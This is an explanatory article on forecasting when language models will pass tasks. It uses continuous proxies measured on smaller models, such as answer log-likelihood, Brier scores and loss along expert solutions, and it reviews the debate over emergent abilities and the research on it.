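# Forecasting when AI models will pass a task from continuous measurements of smaller models

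## What pass/fail scores hide in small models

Forecasting an AI model's abilities means estimating how well it will do on a task before anyone has trained it. The usual evidence comes from smaller, cheaper models of the same kind. On many tasks, every small model scores zero or no better than chance, and then a larger one does the task well, so this evidence looks useless. Developers want better forecasts because large training runs are expensive. People who work on AI safety want them because a dangerous ability could appear in the same way, without warning from earlier models' scores. Since about 2022, researchers have been looking for finer measurements that detect progress in small models while their pass/fail scores are still at zero or chance.

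### Tokens, loss and scale

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed list. The same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "123", which can be written as one, two or three tokens from GPT-4's list. Given some text, the model assigns every token on the list a probability of coming next. To produce an answer, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

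The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If an answer has three tokens and the model assigns each a probability of 0.5 given the tokens before it, the answer has a probability of 0.125. Researchers usually take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and call the result the answer's log-likelihood (here about −2.08).

Pretraining is the long first stage of training. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the model gives more probability to the token that comes next in a huge body of text. The pretraining loss is the average negative log-probability of that token, so lower is better. A model that gave every actual next token a probability of 0.25 would have a loss of about 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 would give a loss of about 0.69.

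Scaling up means training with more parameters, text and computation, usually all together. To study its effect, researchers build a model series, a set of models that differ in size or training length but are otherwise made in the same way, so that they can be compared along one scale. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes a series of eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, the largest of which is OpenAI's GPT-3.

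Two common ways to get a pretrained model to do a particular task are few-shot prompting and fine-tuning. Few-shot prompting puts solved examples in the prompt before the real question, without changing the model's parameters. Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100 examples. Fine-tuning changes the parameters by continuing the training on solved examples of the task, typically thousands or more.

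A benchmark is a set of test questions with a scoring rule, which is very often pass/fail, as when a program either passes its tests or fails them. The target metric is the pass/fail score that a forecaster wants to predict. Its usable threshold is the value above which the ability matters in practice, which depends on the use. A programmer who checks every line may benefit from a model that succeeds one time in five, while someone who runs the code without reading it needs a much higher success rate. A proxy is a finer-grained measurement than pass/fail, taken on weaker models to forecast the target metric.

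### Why a score of zero tells so little

A pass/fail score estimates a model's pass rate, the probability that one attempt succeeds. For weak models, this estimate is very poor.

On a test of 200 questions, each tried once, a model with a true pass rate of 0.01% will score zero about 98% of the time, assuming for simplicity that all the questions are equally hard. A model with a pass rate of 0.1%, ten times higher, will score zero about 82% of the time. The two models will therefore most likely get the same score.

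| True pass rate | Passes expected in 200 attempts | Chance of scoring zero | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02 | 98% | about 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 82% | about 3,000 |
| 1% | 2 | 13% | about 300 |
| 10% | 20 | practically none | 29 |

At 95% confidence, a score of 0 out of 200 rules out only pass rates above roughly 1.5%. The model's true pass rate could still be 1% or one in a million, and models with such different rates are probably at very different distances from the usable threshold.

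The test lacks resolution, which Hu and colleagues define as the smallest difference in probability that an evaluation can detect. More attempts at each question improve the resolution. With fifty tries at each of the 200 questions, or 10,000 attempts, the weaker model would pass about once and the stronger one about ten times, which is usually enough to tell them apart. Using PassUntil, a method that keeps sampling answers until one passes, Hu and colleagues found pass rates of around 0.001% in small models that score zero on a normal test.

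An average pass rate can also hide differences between questions. A rate of 0.1% over 200 questions may mean that the model has a tiny chance on every question, or that it has a 20% chance on one and none on the other 199. A larger model's prospects may differ in the two cases, even though the score is the same.

Multiple-choice tests have the opposite problem, because a model can score well above zero by chance. This chance score, called the guess rate, is 25% on questions with four options. A model that can answer 1% of the questions and guesses on the rest has an expected score of 25.75%. On 200 questions, luck alone moves a score by about 3 percentage points either way, so the 0.75-point gain is too small to detect. Detecting it would take roughly 13,000 questions. Trying each question many times doesn't help much, because every lucky guess still counts as a pass. Hu and colleagues name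 this as a limit of their method, which they apply only where guessing scores zero.

### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Performance stays near random up to some critical scale, then rises well above random. The paper adds that extending the smaller models' curve could not have predicted such an ability, and many readers took this as evidence against forecasting altogether.

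"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" gives examples from several model series. On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 first rose above near-random accuracy at 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models of about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on average. Deciding which tasks count as emergent takes some judgement because "near random" has no exact cutoff, and two of the paper's authors sorted the 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand.

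One of their cases is Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With one example in the prompt, GPT-3 did no better than chance, even at 175 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues suggested that its architecture and training objective might be the reason, and proposed trying a different design at a similar size. Google's PaLM, which kept the same general design, later beat chance at 540 billion parameters. Researchers could not tell from GPT-3's chance-level scores whether the task needed a larger model or a different design.

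Some scores that look flat on a chart are already rising. Google Research's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* describes GPT-3's performance at multi-digit addition as roughly random from 100 million to 13 billion parameters, with a jump after that. For three-digit addition, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports 1% correct at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. On an axis that runs to 100%, the 1% and the 8% both lie near the bottom. But someone who always guessed the most common sum of two three-digit numbers would be right once in 900 tries, so 1% is already well above chance. The score then grew eightfold as the model roughly doubled in size, and tenfold as the model became more than thirteen times larger, so much of the relative improvement came at scores too low to stand out on the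 chart.

### Whose fault the jumps are, and why a forecaster still needs the score

Researchers disagree about whether the jumps come from the models or the metrics. Wei and colleagues treat them as changes in what models can do, but allow that all-or-nothing scoring may exaggerate some of them. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attribute them to the researcher's choice of metric and to test sets too small to measure weak models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) accepts that explanation for only some reported cases, because sharp transitions also show up in continuous measurements. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, argue that near the scale of a jump, training runs that differ only in their random starting point either learn the skill or don't, and the odds of learning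 it change smoothly with scale.

Forecasters need to predict the pass/fail score whether its jumps are real or products of the metric. *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a later blog post by Jason Wei, uses the sum 15 + 23 as an example. An answer of 37 is closer to the correct answer, 38, than −2.591 is, but it is no more useful to someone who wants the sum. If the jumps are products of the metric, the smooth curve underneath is not enough by itself to determine the size at which a model will reliably answer 38. If they are real, the need for a prediction is even greater.

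### What a proxy has to do

*Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023) gives the analogy of someone training to jump a one-metre hurdle. The number of successful jumps stays at zero for a long time and then rises suddenly, while the height of each jump increases steadily from the beginning. Height works as a proxy for success because it differs between athletes who all fail, it rises with training along a curve one can plot, and the hurdle's height is known, so a predicted jump height also predicts whether the athlete will clear it. A proxy for a language task has to meet the same three conditions, which is rarely as easy.

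The measurement must take different values for models that all fail the task. Log-likelihood does this with almost no extra work, since a model gives any possible answer some probability above zero. Suppose a small model gives the right option 10% and a larger one gives it 35%, while both still put more on a wrong option. Both fail the question, but the probability of the right answer has more than tripled. The Brier score, the squared distance between the probabilities a model gives to the options and the true answer, also captures this kind of change. Counting passes over many attempts works too, unless passes are very rare. At a pass rate of one in ten million, a forecaster would need some 30 million attempts to be fairly sure of seeing even one success.

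It must also change with scale in a way that a curve can fit. Pretraining loss is the model case. In the form that Hu and colleagues use,

L = cN^(−α) + L₀

where N is the number of parameters, c and α are positive constants estimated from the data, and L₀ is the loss that would remain however large the model became, because text is partly unpredictable. A handful of well-trained small models can pin down the constants, and the formula then gives a loss for a larger one.

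Performance on single tasks scales much less reliably. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably, and notes that better metrics reduce the irregularity without removing it. The small models themselves may cause part of this irregularity. When Lourie and colleagues tried only 4 or 16 training configurations at each size, they could not see the law for pretraining loss. It appeared at 64 configurations and became accurate at 256.

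Scores also vary by chance between training runs. Zhao and colleagues took one model with half a billion parameters, reset part of it at random 80 times and continued training each copy on the same mixture of data. Some copies ended near 0% on MMLU, unable even to answer in the right format, while others reached 25% or more. The split remained when they measured log-likelihood instead of accuracy. Forecasters usually have only one trained model per size, so they can't tell which group a data point came from.

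The last requirement, that the proxy convert back into the target metric, is the one most often unmet. Wei and colleagues checked six emergent BIG-Bench tasks and found that on all six, the loss on the correct answers improved in small models while the pass/fail scores stayed near random. This was evidence of hidden progress, but it did not let them predict the scale at which the scores would jump. Windows on Theory gives one reason. A real task may require several skills, and people may not know which ones before any model has solved it, so even an exact forecast of the loss may not be enough to predict which tasks a larger model will solve.

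To learn how log-likelihood translates into pass rate on a task, a forecaster needs models for which both numbers are known and the pass rate is above the floor. If every existing model fails the task, the forecaster has to take the conversion from theory or from other tasks, and must state that assumption in the forecast. A pass rate from massive sampling needs no conversion, because it is the target metric measured more finely.

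### The order of the work

1. State the target metric, its guess rate and the usable threshold. "Better than chance" is a poor threshold for almost any practical purpose.
2. Assemble a model series. Mixing models from different developers is risky, because scale is only one of the things that differ between them: Wei and colleagues count 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which PaLM at 62 billion parameters beat chance while LaMDA at 137 billion and GPT-3 at 175 billion did not.
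3. Choose a proxy and measure it on every model in the series, with enough questions and attempts to separate neighbouring models from each other.
4. Fit a curve of the proxy against scale, and look at how far the points scatter around it.
5. Extend the curve to the size of the planned model, with a range of error that widens with the distance.
6. Convert the extended proxy into the target metric and compare the result with the usable threshold.
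7. Check the forecast against a model that played no part in the fit. Hu and colleagues, for example, trained models from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters and predicted the largest one's score at writing code from the smaller ones.

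## Scoring the probability a model gives the correct answer

The proxy that takes the least compute is usually the probability a model gives to the correct answer. A program feeds the model the question followed by the correct answer and records the probability the model gives to each token of the answer. This takes one run per question, because the model doesn't have to produce the answer itself.

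### From token probabilities to three scores

Let x be the prompt (the question and any solved examples before it), and let the answer a consist of n tokens, a₁ to aₙ. The log-likelihood of the answer is

ℓ(a) = ln P(a₁ | x) + ln P(a₂ | x, a₁) + … + ln P(aₙ | x, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

where each term is the logarithm of the probability of one token given everything before it. Raising e to the power ℓ(a) gives the probability of the whole answer. On a task that accepts only one wording, this is also the pass rate of a model that picks tokens at random according to its probabilities, as long as the sum includes the token that ends the answer. Many benchmarks instead have the model take the most probable token at every step (greedy decoding). An answer with a probability of 0.4 may then pass every time or never.

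When a question lists k options, the program can compute the log-likelihood of each one, ℓ₁ to ℓₖ, and work out how the probability divides among them. Option i has the share

pᵢ = e^(ℓᵢ) / (e^(ℓ₁) + … + e^(ℓₖ))

The Brier score uses all of these shares:

B = (p₁ − o₁)² + … + (pₖ − oₖ)²

where oᵢ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Full confidence in the right option gives 0, full confidence in a wrong one gives 2, and an even split over four options gives 0.75. Definitions vary a little. For outcomes with two possibilities, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* counts only the squared error on the outcome that occurred, which is half of the sum above.

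For example, a model might be asked "Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis?" with the options oxygen, carbon dioxide, nitrogen and hydrogen. If "carbon dioxide" is two tokens long and the other options are one token each, a small model might give "carbon" a probability of 0.15 and then "dioxide" 0.8, so the answer has a probability of 0.12 and a log-likelihood of −1.90 − 0.22 = −2.12. The other options get 0.20, 0.05 and 0.03. The four add up to only 0.40 because the model also gives probability to text that isn't on the list. Dividing each by 0.40 gives the correct option a share of 0.30 and the others 0.50, 0.125 and 0.075. The Brier score is (0.30 − 1)² + 0.50² + 0.125² + 0.075² = 0.76. The table compares this model with two imaginary larger ones, P and Q.

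| | Small model | Larger model P | Larger model Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "oxygen" | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| Probability of "carbon dioxide" (correct) | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Probability of "nitrogen" | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Probability of "hydrogen" | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Log-likelihood of the correct answer | −2.12 | −1.43 | −1.43 |
| Correct option's share | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
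| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Pass/fail score | fail | fail | fail |

All three models prefer "oxygen" and fail. Model P is better than the small model on every continuous score. Model Q also gives the correct answer twice the probability that the small model does, but it gives "oxygen" three times the probability, so it is further from passing even though its log-likelihood has improved. It may have learned that the answer is a common gas without learning which one.

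### Answer text or option letter

The example uses the cloze format, which scores the full text of each option after a prompt that doesn't list the options. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists the options with letters, and the program compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D". A hybrid format lists the options without letters and scores their full text.

Robinson and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, argue for scoring the probability of each option's letter rather than its text (the cloze format). The probability of a text depends partly on how common its wording is, so a familiar phrase can score higher than a correct but unusual one. The cloze format also takes more compute, because the model has to run once per option instead of once per question.

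Letters work badly with small models, though, which are the models a forecaster has. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) compared scoring methods on 26 models with 2 billion parameters that differ only in their pretraining data. They scored each model at 11 points during training on 80 tasks in Norwegian, Finnish, French and Spanish. By their criteria, a good method gives scores that rise steadily during training, are clearly distinguishable from chance, and rank the models consistently. They then compared pairs of methods that differ in only one choice. The cloze format won 76% of its comparisons and letters won 20%. For steady improvement, letters won only 2%.

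The gap between the cloze and letter formats narrowed on three larger models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, where cloze won 61% of comparisons and letters won 38%. The gap between the metrics also narrowed. At 2 billion parameters, the probability of the correct answer won 93% of its comparisons and accuracy won 6%; for the larger models, the figures were 63% and 37%. Qian and colleagues treat the larger-model results as suggestive because they come from only three models. Their criteria measure how clear the signal is during training, not whether it correctly forecasts a jump.

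If the target metric scores answer letters, a flat line among small models may come from the format, because the models may have some of the knowledge but be unable to connect it to a letter. Scoring the same questions in the cloze format is an easy way to check. The forecaster should choose the scoring method before looking at results, because the choice can change the conclusion. When Qian and colleagues ranked six Norwegian models by two methods that differed in format, metric, length correction and averaging, the rankings were largely reversed.

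### Length and wording

Each extra token lowers the log-likelihood, so long answers start at a disadvantage. As *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) notes, picking the option with the highest raw sum may often mean picking the shortest one. There are three common corrections:

- Per token: divide ℓ(a) by the number of tokens in the answer.
- Per byte or per character: divide ℓ(a) by the length of the text. In plain English text, one character is one byte.
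- Mutual information: subtract the log-likelihood that the same answer gets after a neutral prompt such as "Answer:". This measures how much the question raised the answer's probability, which removes the advantage of common phrases.

The correction can decide whether a model passes. In the example, the small model's raw sums are −1.61 for "oxygen" and −2.12 for "carbon dioxide", so it fails. The scores are −1.61 and −1.06 per token, and −0.27 and −0.15 per byte. With either correction, "carbon dioxide" scores higher and the model passes, although its probabilities haven't changed.

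Per-token scores are also hard to compare between models, because models split text into tokens differently. *Beyond Metrics* (2024) points out that two models can give every text the same log-likelihood and still get different per-token scores. If another model gave "carbon dioxide" the same log-likelihood but split it into three tokens, its score would be −0.71 instead of −1.06. Per-byte scores avoid this problem because the number of bytes doesn't depend on the model. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, specifies the per-character correction for five benchmarks, including MMLU. It makes no correction on BoolQ, where dividing by length would give the answer "yes" a small advantage over "no" for having one more letter.

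Mutual information did poorly in the comparison by Qian and colleagues. It separated the 2-billion-parameter models from chance better than the other corrections, but its advantage over chance disappeared in the larger models. It was also the worst at showing steady improvement. The per-character correction did better in slightly more than half of its comparisons.

A corrected score is not the probability of an answer. The small model's −0.15 per byte corresponds to an average probability of 0.86 per byte, which doesn't directly measure how often the model would answer "carbon dioxide". The corrected score may be better for following progress, but only the raw sum can be converted into a pass rate. It makes sense to save the raw sum and length of every answer so that both scores are available later.

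Many questions also have several acceptable answers. If a grader would accept both "carbon dioxide" and "CO2", the chance of a correct answer is the sum of their probabilities. With 0.12 for the first and 0.10 for the second, it is 0.22. *Domain Mixture Design via Log-Likelihood Differences for Aligning Language Models* (2026) scores small models by bits per byte, the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the answer's length in bytes. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering with several true answers per question, it averages this score over the true answers instead of summing their probabilities. That suits the paper's purpose of checking how closely one model's probabilities resemble another's.

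Averaging bits per byte across wordings can mislead a forecast because the average can get worse as the model becomes more likely to answer correctly. Suppose a larger model favors one wording and gives "carbon dioxide" a probability of 0.30 and "CO2" 0.01. The chance of a correct answer rises from 0.22 to 0.31, but the average bits per byte worsens from 0.66 to 1.17. Summing the probabilities gives only a lower bound on the pass rate, since nobody can list every acceptable wording of an open-ended answer. The sum may be far below the pass rate if the model prefers wordings that the list omits.

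### Access to the probabilities

Anyone who has a model's weights can compute all of these scores. If a company provides only the text its model writes, an outsider has to sample answers and count the correct ones, which works much worse when correct answers are rare.

*Global PIQA* (2025), a test of commonsense reasoning in more than 100 languages, uses log-probability per byte to score models that have only had pretraining. For instruction-tuned models, which include the vast majority of proprietary ones, it grades the text they generate. A forecaster who put both groups on one curve would be mixing two measurements. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer raise another difficulty, because the probability of the final answer depends on that reasoning.

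### What researchers found when they rescored the jumps

BIG-Bench is a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* recounts how BIG-Bench's creators noticed in 2022 that accuracy on a task could appear to jump while the loss on the correct answers did not, and discussed whether the metric was part of the reason.

Wei and colleagues repeated the comparison for the six tasks mentioned earlier, using LaMDA models. Three of the tasks require a written answer: arithmetic, transliteration from the phonetic alphabet, and unscrambling words. Models with up to 27 billion parameters failed these almost every time. Their loss still improved with scale, though not perfectly evenly, and its curve bent at about the scale where the scores began to rise sharply.

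The other three tasks are multiple-choice, and on these the loss fell for the wrong options as well as the right ones. Wei and colleagues explain that larger models give fewer extremely low probabilities, which raises the average log-probability of every option. Accuracy rose substantially only when the averages for right and wrong options diverged. The log-probability of the correct answer therefore improved long before the models got better at choosing between the options, as with model Q. One of these tasks had only 32 questions, so its curve may be noisy.

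Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested the role of the metric more directly in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*. They used four GPT-3 family models that OpenAI offered to the public, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Each model multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in the prompt. They scored the same outputs in two ways. Exact match gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to anything else. Token edit distance counts the tokens one must add, delete or replace to turn the output into the correct answer. When the answers were four or five digits long, exact-match scores made the familiar jump, while edit distance improved gradually.

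The paper's explanation starts from the probability p that a model gets a single token right. If the tokens are independent, an answer of L tokens is completely correct with probability p^L, and the expected number of wrong tokens is about L(1 − p). For a five-token answer, raising p from 0.3 to 0.6 to 0.9 raises exact match from 0.2% to 8% to 59%, while the expected number of wrong tokens falls evenly, from 3.5 to 2 to 0.5. The paper uses independence as an approximation, since tokens aren't really independent.

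The same calculation implies that small models should have a low but nonzero pass rate on exact match. The researchers checked this by generating more test problems. On the larger test sets, all four models scored above chance on both tasks, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer.

Berti and colleagues reject the conclusion that the jumps disappear, and question whether edit distance measures skill at arithmetic. An answer of 1,234 may be only one token away from the correct 9,234, but it is off by 8,000. The small number of models is another weakness. Brown and colleagues saw GPT-3's arithmetic jump between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, but the four public models include none between 6.7 billion and 175 billion. A smooth curve is easy to draw through four widely spaced points. Testing predictability would have required fitting a curve to the three smaller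 models and using it to forecast the largest.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo could query OpenAI's models but not others with reported jumps, such as PaLM, so for those they used published BIG-Bench results. Jason Wei had labelled by hand which combinations of task, metric and model family showed a jump. Only four of the 39 metrics showed any, and more than 92% of the jumps occurred under two of them, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. This concentration is striking, but interpreting it requires knowing the share of all results that use those two metrics, since a common metric will collect many jumps whatever causes them. When the researchers looked at LaMDA's Brier scores on multiple-choice tasks where it had jumped, the jumps disappeared.

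Scores that give partial credit don't always remove the jump. Wei and colleagues found it in three BIG-Bench tasks with written answers under every such score they tried, including BLEU and ROUGE, which measure the overlap of words between an output and a reference text. Simulations in the appendix to the *Mirage* paper may explain why, since BLEU and one version of ROUGE fell steeply when the error rate per token rose only slightly. BLEU also multiplies together its match rates for sequences of one to four words, so a three-word output that exactly matches its reference can score zero because it has no four-word match. Partial credit is therefore of little help unless the score changes gradually as accuracy per token improves.

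The three researchers also produced jumps on purpose. They trained small image networks whose reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. When they scored the networks by the share of images with an error below a cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. This shows that a metric can create a jump, but not how many of the jumps in language models came about that way. In the preprint, the researchers called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities, but they weakened this in the published version to possibly responsible for some of them.

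### Whether a smooth score shows when the jump will come

These results support the claim that on many tasks with a jump in the pass/fail score, another score improves gradually. They don't show that a forecaster can use the gradually improving score to predict when the target metric will cross the usable threshold, which nobody in these experiments tried to do. The models also date from 2022 or earlier, so the findings need testing on newer ones.

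*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) attributes part of this difficulty to the incorrect options. A multiple-choice score depends on whether the correct option is more probable than a few specific incorrect ones, so predicting it also requires forecasting how their probabilities will change. Models P and Q assign the same log-likelihood to the correct answer, and only the probability of the incorrect answer "oxygen" shows that P is about to pass and Q is not. The paper's data suggest that the probability on incorrect options may follow its own scaling laws, which would make such a forecast possible.

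Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple ran a larger and more recent test in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025). They trained models of up to 17 billion parameters in about 130 experiments and scored them on twelve benchmarks. Log-probability, loss and Brier score all tracked accuracy about equally closely, with an R² above 0.95, meaning that a fitted curve explained over 95% of the variation in accuracy.

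They then compared two ways of forecasting the accuracy of models with more training computation than any used in the fit. The indirect method, which Meta's Llama 3 team had used, predicts the log-likelihood from the amount of computation and then converts that proxy into accuracy. The direct method fits a formula to accuracy itself. The indirect forecasts missed by 6% to 7% on average, compared with about 2% for a simple direct formula. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the larger misses to errors in the first step that the second step magnifies. They also found that the indirect curves often fitted the smaller models better than a direct one did but still extrapolated worse.

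This result is less discouraging for tasks that no model can do yet. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their direct formula only to models that scored at least 5 percentage points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy, and they found extrapolation unreliable below an amount of computation that differs by task. When every existing model scores at chance, the direct formula therefore has no data to fit. Log-likelihoods can still be fitted, although the Apple experiments measured how they convert into accuracy only on tasks the models could already partly do.

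## Scoring a model along an expert's worked solution

The probability of the correct answer is a useful proxy when the answer follows fairly directly from the question. On a hard mathematics problem, a model usually needs to write hundreds or thousands of tokens of working first. If x is the problem, a the correct answer and r any piece of working the model might write, then

P(correct) = sum over all r of P(r | x) × P(a | x, r)

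Nobody can list every possible working r. Scoring the answer straight after the question leaves r out and measures how well the model guesses without working. Answers in the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model may give the right one a probability of about 1 in 1,000 whether it can do none of the steps or most of them.

In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) compared a model with 1 billion parameters to one with 13 billion at 15 points in training, each time after both had processed the same amount of text. For six benchmarks, they fitted curves to predict the large model's score from a measurement on the small one. On average, the probability the small model assigned to the correct answer explained 19% of the variation in the large model's scores, its accuracy explained 30%,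 and its loss on a written-out solution explained 87%.

### Loss along a worked solution

To measure that loss, a program gives the model the problem followed by a complete solution from a person or a stronger model. For each token of the solution, it records the probabilities the model gave before reading that token. A model that would go wrong at step 2 of its own attempt still gets a score at step 3, because the expert's step 2 is in its context. The model writes nothing, unlike in expert best-of-N, where an expert picks the best of several continuations the model writes.

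The probability of the whole solution can be far below the pass rate, because the model could write many other correct solutions. A 300-token solution with a probability of 0.7 per token has a probability of about 1 in 10⁴⁶. Researchers therefore usually average the loss over tokens and have to find by experiment how that average relates to the pass rate.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, looked for that relation with Pythia, an open series of eight models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They used 128 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and 128 from MATH, a set of harder competition questions. With G as the average likelihood of the benchmark's own reference solutions, they fitted

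−ln(pass rate) = ξ + K × (−ln G)^κ

where ξ, K and κ are constants, and the pass rate is the chance that at least one of a fixed number of attempts succeeds. When they fitted the constants to cheaper models and predicted the most expensive one, the errors were about as large as those of a formula that uses only the amount of training computation. The constants were more stable, though. On GSM8K they settled on models that had used about 100,000 times less computation than the target, while the computation formula needed models within a factor of about 100. On MATH, this advantage disappeared, and Schaeffer and colleagues don't know why. They also leave open why the likelihood of one particular solution predicts the pass rate so well when so many other solutions exist.

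The MiniCPM Team, which builds small models for phones and laptops, used the same idea in a test called ScalingBench, described in *MiniCPM4* (2025). OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote reasoning steps for benchmark questions, and the team measured each model's loss on those steps and the answer. The team then fitted an S-shaped curve from loss to benchmark score, using models with 0.36 to 4 billion parameters. The curve also matched models with 7 and 80 billion parameters that were not used in the fit. The models all split text into tokens in the same way, which made their losses comparable. The curve only converts a loss into a score, so a forecaster would still have to predict the loss.

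### rBridge: weighting the loss by a stronger model's confidence

Koh and colleagues found two weaknesses in a plain average of token losses. ScalingBench's text includes formatting phrases such as "Final Answer:", which rarely appear in pretraining data and add noise to a small model's loss. The average also gives every token equal weight, although a line break matters less to the solution than a phrase such as "sum modulo 9".

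Their method, rBridge, keeps only the reasoning that GPT-4o wrote and discards the final answer. It then multiplies the small model's loss on each token by a weight:

score = average over tokens of [ −ln pᵢ × (wᵢ − w_min) / (w_max − w_min) ]

Here pᵢ is the probability the small model gave to token i, and wᵢ is the probability GPT-4o gave to the same text. Because the two models may split text into tokens differently, the program computes wᵢ for each letter and averages over the token. The fraction rescales the weights so that the smallest in each solution is 0 and the largest is 1. The idea is that GPT-4o gives higher probability to steps the problem dictates than to steps it could have phrased in several ways.

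In the comparison of the 1-billion and 13-billion-parameter models, rBridge explained 87.4% of the variation and missed held-out scores by 1.38 percentage points on average. The same GPT-4o reasoning without the weights explained 86.7% and missed by 1.46 points, so nearly all of the improvement over the probability of the answer came from supplying the reasoning. Most of the held-out scores lay between scores used in the fit, which makes the test better evidence of interpolation than of extrapolation.

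Koh and colleagues then applied a fitted curve to a second training dataset. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on that dataset and used it to predict the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model. The prediction was within 1.5 points of the true score on four of five benchmarks, but on CommonsenseQA the prediction was 54.3% and the true score was 44.6%. Fitting the curve requires at least one trained model of the target size, so the method suits a developer choosing data for a model of a familiar size better than someone forecasting the performance of a size that nobody has trained.

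### Eighty measures from one reading

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, record much more than the loss at each token. Suppose the expert's next token is "18", and the model's list has only four tokens, to which it gives these probabilities: "16" 0.40, "18" 0.25, "20" 0.20 and "12" 0.15. The ten core measures then take these values:

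| Core measure | What it records | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Negative logarithm of the probability of the expert's token | 1.39 |
| Top-1 accuracy | 1 if the expert's token is the model's first choice, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Top-2, top-3 and top-5 accuracy (three measures) | 1 if it is among the model's first two, three or five choices | 1 each |
| Entropy | How evenly the model spreads its probability, from 0 to 1 | 0.95 |
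| Rank | Place of the expert's token in the model's order | 2 |
| Reciprocal rank | 1 divided by the rank | 0.5 |
| Margin | Highest probability minus that of the expert's token | 0.15 |
| Wrong-confidence | Highest probability if the first choice is wrong, otherwise 0 | 0.40 |

The program takes a weighted average of the values for all tokens. The weights can be set in eight ways. In the table, p is the probability of the expert's token, H is the entropy, f is the token's frequency in all the expert solutions, and L is the token's cross-entropy.

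| Weighting | Weight | Tokens that count most |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | All equally |
| Probability | p | Those the model expected |
| Expert disagreement | 1 − p | Those the model did not expect |
| Entropy | H | Those where the model is unsure |
| Inverse entropy | 1 − H | Those where the model is sure |
| Frequency | f | Common ones |
| Inverse frequency | 1 − f | Rare ones |
| Gaussian | e^(−(L − mean L)² / 2σ²), with σ the standard deviation of L | Those with a typical loss for that solution |

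For a core measure m and a weighting w, the score on one solution is

Φ = (s·m₁·w₁ + … + s·m_T·w_T) / (w₁ + … + w_T)

where T is the number of tokens and s is +1 or −1, so that a higher score always means a better model. The score for a benchmark is the average over its problems. Ten measures and eight weightings give 80 proxies from a single reading of each solution.

The choice of weights can change the score a lot. Suppose a model's top prediction matches the expert on three easy tokens, each with an entropy of 0.1, but not on a fourth with an entropy of 0.7. Its top-1 accuracy is 0.75 with uniform weights and 0.30 with entropy weights.

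Patel and colleagues scored only the last 1,000 tokens of each solution, which worked better than scoring the whole solution. Computing the measures took less than five minutes per evaluation, while a single ordinary run of a 100-problem benchmark took about two hours.

### Ranking 18 models on six hard benchmarks

The 18 models in the main test had 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and came from six families. All had received further training to reason at length before answering. The benchmarks covered competition mathematics, science, engineering and programming. Three other models, Kimi-K2.5, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3-Next-80B, wrote the expert solutions.

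The researchers used Spearman's rank correlation to compare each proxy's ordering of the models with the ordering by benchmark score. The correlation is 1 for identical orderings and about 0 for unrelated ones. They chose or fitted each proxy on four benchmarks, using the known scores of a random 60% of the models, then ranked all 18 models on the other two benchmarks. They repeated this for all 15 ways of leaving out two benchmarks, with 20 random draws of models.

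| Proxy | Mean rank correlation | Uses known benchmark scores |
|---|---|---|
| rBridge | 0.33 | No |
| Loss on general web text | 0.36 | No |
| Best single measure | 0.54 | Yes, to choose it |
| Three measures combined | 0.78 | Yes, to choose and weight them |
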